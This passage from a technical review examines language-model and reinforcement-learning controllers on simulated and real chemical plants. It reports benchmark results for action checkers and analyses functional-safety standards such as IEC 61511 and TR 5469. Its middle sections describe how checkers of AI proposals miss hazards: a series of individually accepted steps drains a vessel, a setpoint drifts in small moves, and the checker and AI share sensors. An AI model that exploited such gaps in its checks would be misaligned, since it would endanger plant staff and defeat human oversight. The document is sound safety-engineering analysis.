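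A model could change nine setpoints within fixed ranges but had no command for moving a valve. It could also start one of four pre-audited procedures, such as a 25% production cut, or switch on two ready-made control features, one that corrects the mix of reactants and one that cuts production as a limit approaches. Its other options were to do nothing or to order a shutdown, which counted as a failure. The software queried the model when an alarm sounded and every two hours, and applied each accepted action after a simulated delay of three minutes.

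There were 13 scenarios, each run three times with different measurement noise, for 39 episodes of up to 48 simulated hours:

| Controller | Episodes within limits, out of 39 |
|---|---|
| Basic control, both features off | 24 |
| Basic control, both features on | 39 |
| Fixed rule table | 39 |
| Claude Sonnet-5, high reasoning effort (the main model) | 39 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39 |
| Claude Sonnet-5, low reasoning effort | 38 |
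| GLM-5.2 | 37 |

The plant tripped 15 times under basic control because Alhazmi chose five disturbances that always tripped it with the two features off and never did with them on. A controller could therefore succeed just by switching on the right feature, and a fixed table of responses to alarms did as well as the main model.

The main model was better at diagnosis than the rule table. It named the cause in all 15 episodes that basic control lost, while the rule table named it in 2, though an episode counted as correct if any of the model's successive diagnoses was right. The model was also cautious, running one reactant feed about 19% lower than the plant's own advanced control did.

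Every proposal had to pass a checker before it took effect. The checker compared the proposal with fixed limits and, for setpoint changes and the two features, simulated the next six hours. Removing the checker changed no outcome for the main model, which still kept all 39 episodes within limits. This doesn't show that checkers are unnecessary, because there was little for this one to prevent. It had rejected only three of the main model's proposals, all at or slightly beyond a fixed limit. It rejected 27 of GLM-5.2's proposals, but Alhazmi didn't test that model without the checker.

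Across the four model configurations, three of 156 episodes ended in a trip. In one, Claude Sonnet-5 at low effort mistook a change in the reactants for a sticking valve, and the stripper overfilled. The other two involved GLM-5.2. It drained the stripper in one by intervening in a disturbance that would have corrected itself, and overfilled it in the other after switching from a correct diagnosis to a wrong one. Both GLM-5.2 trips resulted from a series of actions that the checker had accepted individually.

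The models intervened in 42 of the 60 episodes that needed no intervention, but only one of those 42 ended in a trip. In a real plant, each needless intervention could also disturb something the simulation leaves out.

### Five ways of checking an action

*OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) compared checkers on a simulated reactor and distillation column with eight control loops and 11 protective trips. The language models could change setpoints and throughput, start standby pumps and operate a few auxiliary systems such as emergency cooling. Without the language models, the plant stopped in 18 of 20 fault scenarios.

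One configuration checked only that a command was valid, and the other four added a further check. In the first of these, a second call to the same language model judged the proposal. The next simulated 30 minutes of operation with an exact copy of the plant. Another applied fixed rules based on ADMITBench, which require the model to cite real plant data, name the hazard, stay within its authority and follow the procedure. The last combined these rules with a simulation. The table gives the number of plant stops in 20 scenarios:

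| Model | No further check | Language-model judge | Simulation | Rules | Rules and simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, deciding every 5 minutes | 9 | 11 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| GPT-5 nano, deciding after new events | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Mistral 7B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13 | 15 | 12 | 7 | 9 |

The last three models also decided only after new events. Each combination ran once per scenario, so a difference of one or two stops may be due to chance. The effect was largest for Llama 3.2 3B, the weakest model. When it checked its own proposals, it did slightly worse than with no check, perhaps because a model that makes a bad proposal may also approve it. With the rules as the check, it stopped the plant 7 times instead of 13.

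The rules may have helped by guiding the model as well as by blocking mistakes. When a single pump failed, the unchecked Llama model did nothing. Under the rules, the model had to fill in a structured record and received an explanation for each rejection, and it started the standby pump within two and a half minutes. Vyas and Mercangöz point out that the experiment can't separate the effect of the guidance from the effect of the blocking.

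In four scenarios the condenser, which turns the column's vapour back into liquid, lost most of its cooling. A separate analysis found that no type of action in its catalogue could keep the plant within its limits on its own. A combination of actions might have worked, but a checker that evaluates one action at a time can only reject everything or refer the decision to a person. A safety filter would also have no single safe action to substitute.

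The simulated clock stopped while the models computed each decision, so the tests left out any change in the plant during that delay. Mistral 7B with the simulation check averaged 405 seconds per decision on the researchers' own hardware, and V-1's level can rise nearly 0.7 m in that time. GPT-5 nano took 8 seconds without a further check and 118 with the simulation check.

### Safe steps that add up to a trip

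One OperAItor fault partly blocked the reactor's hydrogen vent. Without an AI, the plant stopped after about 178 minutes. The unchecked GPT-5 nano kept it running longer by repeatedly cutting throughput and changing the pressure setpoint. This protected the reactor, but the model also drained a drum in the distillation section, and the low level stopped the plant at 237 minutes, after the fault had ended.

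A single setpoint can also do damage. In another scenario, the drum was leaking and the model lowered the drum's level setpoint, keeping it within its permitted range. The loop drew off more liquid to reach the new target, and the plant stopped after about 23 minutes instead of 46.

A distillation study shows how a checker can miss a slow drift. Rosenthal (2026), in *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, had a language model propose two purity setpoints every five minutes. The checker simulated the next 30 minutes, tested nine constraints, and replaced any rejected proposal with the last accepted one. After a 20% increase in feed, the unchecked model sometimes treated the disturbed column's current purity as its new target. In six of ten runs at one operating point, the column repeatedly drifted and the model moved the target to match.

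The checker accepted all the early steps because each was safe for the next 30 minutes. It intervened only when the column was close to a limit, and then held the column at the last accepted setpoint, which had already drifted. The checker cut the 95th-percentile error from 11.5 to 0.77, but none of the runs that Rosenthal examined returned to the original target within the hour. Adding one instruction to the prompt stopped the drift in all ten runs.

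A specification can also limit drift directly. If an operator chooses a target for V-1, the constraint

G (|AI's setpoint − operator's target| ≤ 0.3 m)

stops the AI from moving far away in small steps. It wouldn't prevent a vessel elsewhere from draining. For that, a checker would have to ask whether the whole plant can still recover after each action, as with the recoverable sets described earlier, and not only whether it stays within its limits for the next half hour.

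### These limits did not come from hazard studies

The experiments test how well a controller and its checker follow limits, but none tests whether engineers can derive the right limits from a HAZOP study. The Tennessee Eastman trip limits are part of the simulation. Vyas and Mercangöz state that they defined their trips for the benchmark, without a HAZOP study or a formal choice of safety integrity level. ADMITBench's developers wrote its two plant profiles themselves. ADMITBench reports no results for any model, and Misra and colleagues say it doesn't replace a HAZOP study or LOPA.

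Rosenthal's results show how much the choice of limits matters. The checker blocked 590 of 1,839 proposals, 534 of them because one of the nine constraints capped the purity of the top product at 99%, which was also the target. Under ordinary control, purity often settled a few hundredths of a percentage point above the target, so the checker blocked even proposals to leave the target unchanged. At one operating point, it rejected the first proposal in all 50 runs, and none of the runs could start because there was no earlier setpoint to fall back on.

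A HAZOP team would be unlikely to call slightly purer product dangerous. Still, 318 of the 590 blocks were useful, because the checker replaced a worse proposal with the original target. Rosenthal recommends keeping targets inside the limits by at least as much as the ordinary control overshoots.

### Commands to pumps and valves

Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *From Detection to Action*, gave a language model more direct control over a simulation of four connected tanks. The model chose which pumps to run and which on-off valves to open. A simulation and fixed rules checked each plan, and a separate safety system took over if the model found no acceptable plan in time.

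GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in all 50 runs that included a fault, and the older GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 41. (The paper's totals of 60 and 51 appear to include ten runs without a fault.) GPT-4o-mini never left out a needed pump or valve, but it switched on extra ones. For example, when the main pump was failing, the model often started it even though the plan was to do without it. A list of permitted equipment for each plan would have prevented this.

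On a simulated reactor, the same models could change only setpoints. GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in 28 of 30 runs and GPT-4o-mini in 23. GPT-4o-mini did worst when the cooling valve stuck nearly shut, where it succeeded in 4 of 10 runs and never recovered after its first proposal was rejected. The two simulated plants had different faults and tasks, so the results don't show whether changing setpoints is safer than sending direct commands.

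Each planning or action step took about 2 to 4 seconds, and a whole recovery usually took 30 to 55 seconds. Vyas and colleagues consider this fast enough for batch processes and supervision, but not for systems that must respond in milliseconds. They also note that the simulation can only check responses to faults that someone has already modelled.

### Controllers in real plants

At least one chemical plant has given a learned controller more direct authority. In a company statement, Yokogawa (2022) reported that its reinforcement learning system, which learns by trial and error, had run a distillation column in Japan for 35 days. Yokogawa (2023) then announced that the plant's owner, ENEOS Materials, had formally adopted the system after a test lasting almost a year. Yokogawa called this the world's first formal adoption of such a system for direct control of a plant. According to Yokogawa's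 undated *"A world's first" is now routine*, the system is still in use.

The choice of column may have mattered as much as the algorithm. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* quotes a manager at ENEOS Materials who said the company didn't want to replace ordinary or advanced control where it already worked well. The team looked for a process that still needed frequent action by operators. The column it chose had no well-performing loop for the AI to supervise.

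Honeywell has demonstrated its Experion Cognition system at a Borouge plant in Ruwais, Abu Dhabi. The company's announcement, *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations* (Hydrocarbon Processing, 2026), describes a live proof of concept that makes both recommendations and automated decisions. Borouge planned more demonstrations while it considered wider use.

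Evonik Oxeno's AI only advises operators. The system, called COMPAS, is used at Marl in Germany and Antwerp in Belgium. It learned from more than a million simulated operating scenarios and recommends efficient settings within seconds, and the operator decides whether to use them. Evonik says steam use per unit of product fell by about 6% in the first applications. All of these accounts come from the companies themselves, which report energy use and continued operation but not how often the systems caused alarms or trips.

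### Weighing the case for setpoints

Letting the AI move setpoints has two advantages over letting it move valves. The ordinary control loops keep responding quickly, so the AI and its checker have minutes to work instead of seconds. The plant's HAZOP study also remains more relevant, because the HAZOP team assumed those loops would be running.

The simulations show that keeping each setpoint within its range isn't enough to prevent trips. A setpoint within its range can empty a leaking drum, and a series of individually harmless changes can drain a vessel elsewhere. Setpoints also can't produce every action the plant may need. If a valve is already fully open, raising its loop's flow setpoint achieves nothing, and no setpoint will start a standby pump.

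Many of the successful recoveries relied on switching on something engineers had prepared. In Alhazmi's study it was the two control features, and in OperAItor it was often a standby pump. A short list of pre-approved procedures may therefore add more safety than wider setpoint ranges.

Language models also seem poorly suited to replacing a good control loop. When the task in Rosenthal's study was to hold the column steady against disturbances, the unchecked language model's 95th-percentile error was about ten times that of model predictive control, which calculates its moves from equations. However, the language model did nearly three times better than model predictive control when the column had to reach a new operating point.

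V-1's owner could divide the work in the same way. The AI would choose a target level between 1.2 and 2.3 m, no more than 0.3 m from the operator's target, and could start the procedure that halves the inflow. The loop would still control the valve. The owner would also need to limit how often the AI may change the target, since each change alters the flow to the equipment that V-1 feeds.

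## Where does the controller stand relative to the safety instrumented system?

V-1's trip closes the inlet at 4.0 m whether an AI or an ordinary loop let the level rise. A company that installs an AI controller might leave the trip unchanged. It might also want a proven action checker to count as protection, or want AI to perform part of the trip's function. IEC 61511, which covers process plants, and the more general IEC 61508 largely determine how much of this is acceptable.

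### What a SIL measures

A safety integrity level (SIL) limits how often a safety function may fail dangerously, meaning that it doesn't act when the plant needs it. The measure depends on how often that need arises:

| SIL | Needed at most once a year: chance of failure each time | Needed more often: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 million |
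| 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1 billion |

V-1's trip fails 1 time in 100, which is the lowest failure probability that SIL 1 covers. No single safety system may be credited with a failure probability below SIL 4's range. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), a voting draft of the next IEC 61508, keeps that limit because it reflects what fairly complex systems can currently achieve.

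A SIL also covers design mistakes, such as a wrong trip point or a missing latch. IEC says in the draft that engineers generally can't quantify the probability of failures caused by such mistakes. The standard therefore prescribes design, review and testing methods that get stricter at higher levels. A company that has met all the requirements may claim the target. This matters for AI because nearly all of a trained network's errors are of this kind.

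### What independence requires

Under IEC 61511, an ordinary control system that doesn't meet the standard must be separate enough that it can't compromise the safety system. In practice, this usually means separate sensors, logic and valves. The two systems may share a device whose failure would both create a dangerous situation and disable the trip only if an analysis shows that the overall risk is acceptable.

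V-1 would probably not meet this rule, because the controller adjusts the same inlet valve that the trip closes. If the valve sticks open, neither can stop the flow. Suppose this happens once in 100 years while the drum is filling, and an operator stops the flow some other way nine times in ten. The drum then overfills 0.001 times a year from this cause alone, which is ten times its target rate. The usual remedy is to add a second valve to the same pipe and let only the trip operate it. The second valve is more important with an AI controller, because constant small adjustments could wear out a shared valve sooner than the trip's designers expected.

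The AI may read data from the safety system but must not be able to change anything in it, including trip points. A link that carries data only from the safety system to the AI is easier to defend than password protection.

### Two limits on ordinary control

IEC 61511 limits how much credit a company can give an ordinary control system, and both of its limits apply to an AI controller.

A company is not allowed to assume that its control system fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours, which is about 0.09 failures a year, or one in 11 years. SIL 1 begins at this rate on the hourly scale, so a company that wants to claim a lower rate has to build the control system to the safety standard. This applies even if the system has a perfect operating record or there is a proof about its neural network.

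The limit is only a minimum, so if the AI creates one dangerous situation a year, the company has to use that figure in its LOPA. The figure should include situations that arise without any breakdown, for example because the AI keeps V-1 too full.

The other limit concerns protection that runs in the ordinary control system, such as an alarm or a simple interlock. Each such layer may reduce the estimated risk by at most a factor of 10. If the control system also caused the problem, only one of these layers counts, and it must be independent of whatever failed. V-1's alarm and operator are already credited with a factor of 10. If the alarm runs in the ordinary control system, an action checker there can't add another.

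### What the standards say about AI

The current IEC 61508 dates from 2010. Its software part mentions AI on one line of a table of design techniques, as "artificial intelligence – fault correction", where software diagnoses and corrects faults while the system runs. The standard makes no recommendation for or against this technique at SIL 1 and advises against it at SIL 2 and above. A company may depart from this advice if it can justify doing so to an assessor. The entry was not written for trained networks, and it doesn't cover AI outside the safety system.

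ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), a technical report usually called TR 5469, notes that mature safety standards don't deal with AI and that some forbid it. TR 5469 sorts AI by its role, or "usage level":

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example for V-1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | Part of a safety function | A network decides when to close the inlet |
| B | Helps to develop a safety function | A language model drafts the trip's program |
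| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | A controller changes how often the trip has to act |
| D | Outside, with safeguards that prevent any effect | A program writes production reports |

Levels A and B are each divided in two, depending on whether the AI can make decisions automatically.

The report also defines three technology classes. Engineers can develop and review class I technology under existing safety standards. For class II, those standards are sufficient only when combined with additional methods. For class III, nobody knows a sufficient set of methods. A small network that reproduces V-1's mass balance might be in class I or II, because engineers can compare it with known physics. A large language model probably belongs in class III.

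*Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, from KAN, a German commission on workplace safety standards, objects that the scheme ignores the actual risk of the whole system. For example, an AI inside V-1's trip would have the same usage level whether the drum held water or petrol. KAN also questions classes that depend only on compliance with safety standards, because those standards do not yet address AI.

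Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, argues that TR 5469 doesn't fit adaptive controllers, which keep adjusting themselves during operation. TR 5469 describes AI as a model that holds knowledge and a conventional algorithm that consults it, for example to make a prediction. Ladkin's counterexample is a modified F-15 fighter that NASA flew in the early 2000s, in which a neural network altered the commands to the aircraft's control surfaces. The network was part of the control loop, and its output was a command. The mismatch may be less serious than Ladkin suggests, since TR 5469 mentions prediction only as an example. But an AI controller for V-1 would resemble the F-15's network more than the AI that TR 5469 describes.

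TR 5469 contains no requirements, although Ladkin points out that courts may still treat such a document as evidence of good practice. Its planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will contain requirements, and those in Part 1 are for use alongside existing safety standards, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN. The British standards body BSI explains that experts from the AI and functional safety committees are writing the series together. The comment period on a committee draft of Part 3, which gives examples, closed on 11 April 2026 (ISO/IEC), and no part appears to have been published by early December.

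The third edition of IEC 61508 is further along. Voting on the final text closed on 13 November 2026, and publication is expected in early 2027 (IEC, 2026). The 2025 draft covers class I software, and class II only in combination with TS 22440. It mentions class III only in a note that SILs can apply to the hardware it runs on. The draft of the software part is less clear, because the sentence on BSI's page that lists classes II and III doesn't specify whether the standard applies to them. If the new edition is published before TS 22440, its route for class II software will rely on an unfinished document.

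The EU's AI Act adds legal duties for high-risk systems, including risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. An AI system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that needs an outside assessment under EU product law, as some pressure equipment does. It is also high-risk if it is a safety component used to run critical infrastructure such as the gas supply. AI inside a trip could qualify under either rule, depending on the plant. An AI controller outside the safety system is a less clear case, because the Act's definition of a safety component extends to components whose failure endangers people. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

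### AI inside the trip

Suppose V-1's owner replaces the level switch in the trip with a neural network that infers the level from flows, temperatures and pump vibration. The owner then has to show that the network fails at most 1 time in 100. If the tests are independent and resemble real overfills, 299 successes in a row would show this with 95% confidence. Showing at most 1 failure in 1,000 with the same confidence would take 2,995.

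Overfills are easy to simulate, so these numbers are achievable. But the simulator may omit the same situations as the training data, and then thousands of successes would be weak evidence of how the network would perform on the real drum. Ladkin writes that statistical evidence is controversial for safety software, and that the techniques in IEC 61508 don't handle a program whose inner workings nobody can analyse. The network would also have to stop learning once the tests began. ISO/IEC warns that continuous learning moves a system away from its tested behaviour.

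Even with a good test record, the owner would have no accepted way to claim a SIL for a class II or III network today. A company could try to build an assurance case, which is a structured argument backed by evidence. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety*, from Britain's Institution of Engineering and Technology, gives guidance on how to do so. There is little reason to try this for V-1, because a float switch is enough. AI is more useful where no simple instrument exists, for example in recognising a gas leak on camera.

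In those cases the AI can be allowed to start a trip but not to prevent one. For V-1, the logic would be

close inlet = HH ∨ MS ∨ AI

where HH is the high-high level, MS is the manual shutdown and AI is the network's own request. If the network misses an overfill, the ordinary trip still acts, so the company doesn't need to claim any credit for the network. It does need to limit false trips.

Using AI to draft the trip's program is easier, because engineers can model-check the finished program like any other and the AI is no longer involved when the plant runs. According to IEC's list of changes, the new edition of IEC 61508 adds requirements for software tools used in development. These may apply to both the AI and the model checker.

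### Can a verified checker count as protection?

An action checker is a more promising candidate for the LOPA than a neural network, because it can be a short conventional program. But proving that V-1's checker never accepts an unsafe action would not by itself justify adding it to the LOPA with a claim that it fails 1 time in 1,000.

IEC 61511 limits a checker in the ordinary control system to a risk reduction factor of 10. To claim more, the company has to build the checker as a safety instrumented function, with its own SIL, suitable hardware, regular testing and controlled changes. A proof of the checker's program is useful evidence there, and IEC 61508 recommends formal methods more strongly at the highest SIL. But the proof covers only the program, and the sensor, computer or valve can still fail.

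To count as a protection layer, the checker must also be able to detect a rising level in the drum and close the inlet itself. If V-1's outlet shuts and the AI sends no command, a checker that can only reject commands cannot stop the drum from filling.

*Shared sensors.* Suppose that a fifth of the dangerous situations that V-1's AI creates come from a false level reading, and the checker uses the same instrument. Even a perfect program misses that fifth, so it reduces the risk by a factor of 5 at most. In general, if a fraction f of the dangerous situations has a cause that also defeats the checker, then

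risk reduction ≤ 1 / f

A factor of 10 is justified only if shared causes account for no more than 10% of those situations. A factor of 100 requires no more than 1%, and no proof about the program can show that the share is that low.

Suppose the simulator the AI learned on and the checker both use 10 m² as V-1's cross-section. Pipework inside the drum takes up a fifth of that area, so the level can rise 0.125 m per minute instead of 0.1 m. At a reading of 3.3 m, the checker lets the AI leave the inlet fully open until its next turn. The true level may be 3.4 m, and it could then reach 4.15 m six minutes later, although the checker's model predicted at most 4.0 m.

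The same mistake affects the trip much less because the trip responds to a measured level instead of a prediction. The level stops at about 4.23 m, still well below 4.5 m. A separate model for the checker would help only if a different team built it from different data, since a copy of the simulator would contain the same pipework error.

If the AI and the checker run on one server, a crash stops both. The AI might also use so much processing time that the checker responds late. The proof would not cover this delay if it relied on the checker running on schedule. A single faulty update or stolen password could change both programs. The checker should have its own computer, and the valve should close if that computer stops responding. According to IEC, the hardware part of the new IEC 61508 introduces requirements on such common-cause failures.

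An owner can benefit from a checker without claiming it as a protection layer. If the checker prevents most of the AI's mistakes, the two together may get down to the 0.09 dangerous failures a year that the standard allows for ordinary control. The owner then can't also count the checker as protection against the same mistakes, because the lower failure rate already includes its effect.

### AI in ordinary control, with the trip untouched

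IEC 61511 doesn't forbid AI in the ordinary control system, and TR 5469 covers the case where a conventional safety function protects equipment that an AI controls. The owner needs evidence that the AI can't interfere with the trip, a defensible estimate of how often the trip will have to act, and a check that the AI can't make the process change faster than the trip can respond.

The last of these is easy for V-1. The trip may activate at a true level of 4.1 m, and the valve takes a minute to close, which leaves room for the level to rise 0.4 m in that minute. Rising that far would take an inflow of 240 m³/h, four times the maximum. A reactor may have less room, and an AI that changes several valves at once might start a reaction too fast for a trip designed for one fault at a time.

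Supporters of AI control can argue that the arrangement is acceptable now. Engineers add a safety system because they expect ordinary control to fail, and the system can act regardless of why the level is high. V-1's trip stops the level at 4.2 m whatever the AI's reasoning. Requiring proof that the AI is safe as well would hold it to a standard that no ordinary controller has had to meet.

The argument depends on the trip staying in place. In 2018 an experimental Uber car killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to Ladkin, Uber had disabled Volvo's built-in automatic braking system in favour of its own. Uber's system kept changing its classification of the obstacle and braked only a fraction of a second before the collision. A plant could make a similar mistake more gradually, for example by testing the trip less often because the AI seems to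 run the drum well.

The objection that remains even with a well-maintained trip is that engineers chose its SIL for a conventional controller. This table shows how good the trip must be to keep V-1 at 0.0001 overfills a year if an AI makes the trip act more often or the alarm less independent:

| Dangerous situations caused by the controller | Alarm still independent? | Trip may fail at most | SIL needed |
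|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 a year | Yes | 1 in 100 | 1 |
| 0.1 a year | No | 1 in 1,000 | 2 |
| 1 a year | Yes | 1 in 1,000 | 2 |
| 1 a year | No | 1 in 10,000 | 3 |

Each figure is the best value in its level's range. In the worst case, V-1 needs a SIL 3 trip but has only a SIL 1 trip, even though nobody has changed the trip itself. IEC 61511 requires a SIL 3 function to keep working after one dangerous hardware fault, so the owner would have to duplicate the trip's valve and sensor.

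For V-1, the objection is the stronger argument because the trip has no margin. AI control is still possible if the owner either improves the trip or restricts the AI. Either way, the owner should redo the LOPA before the AI takes control and record every time the trip acts afterwards.
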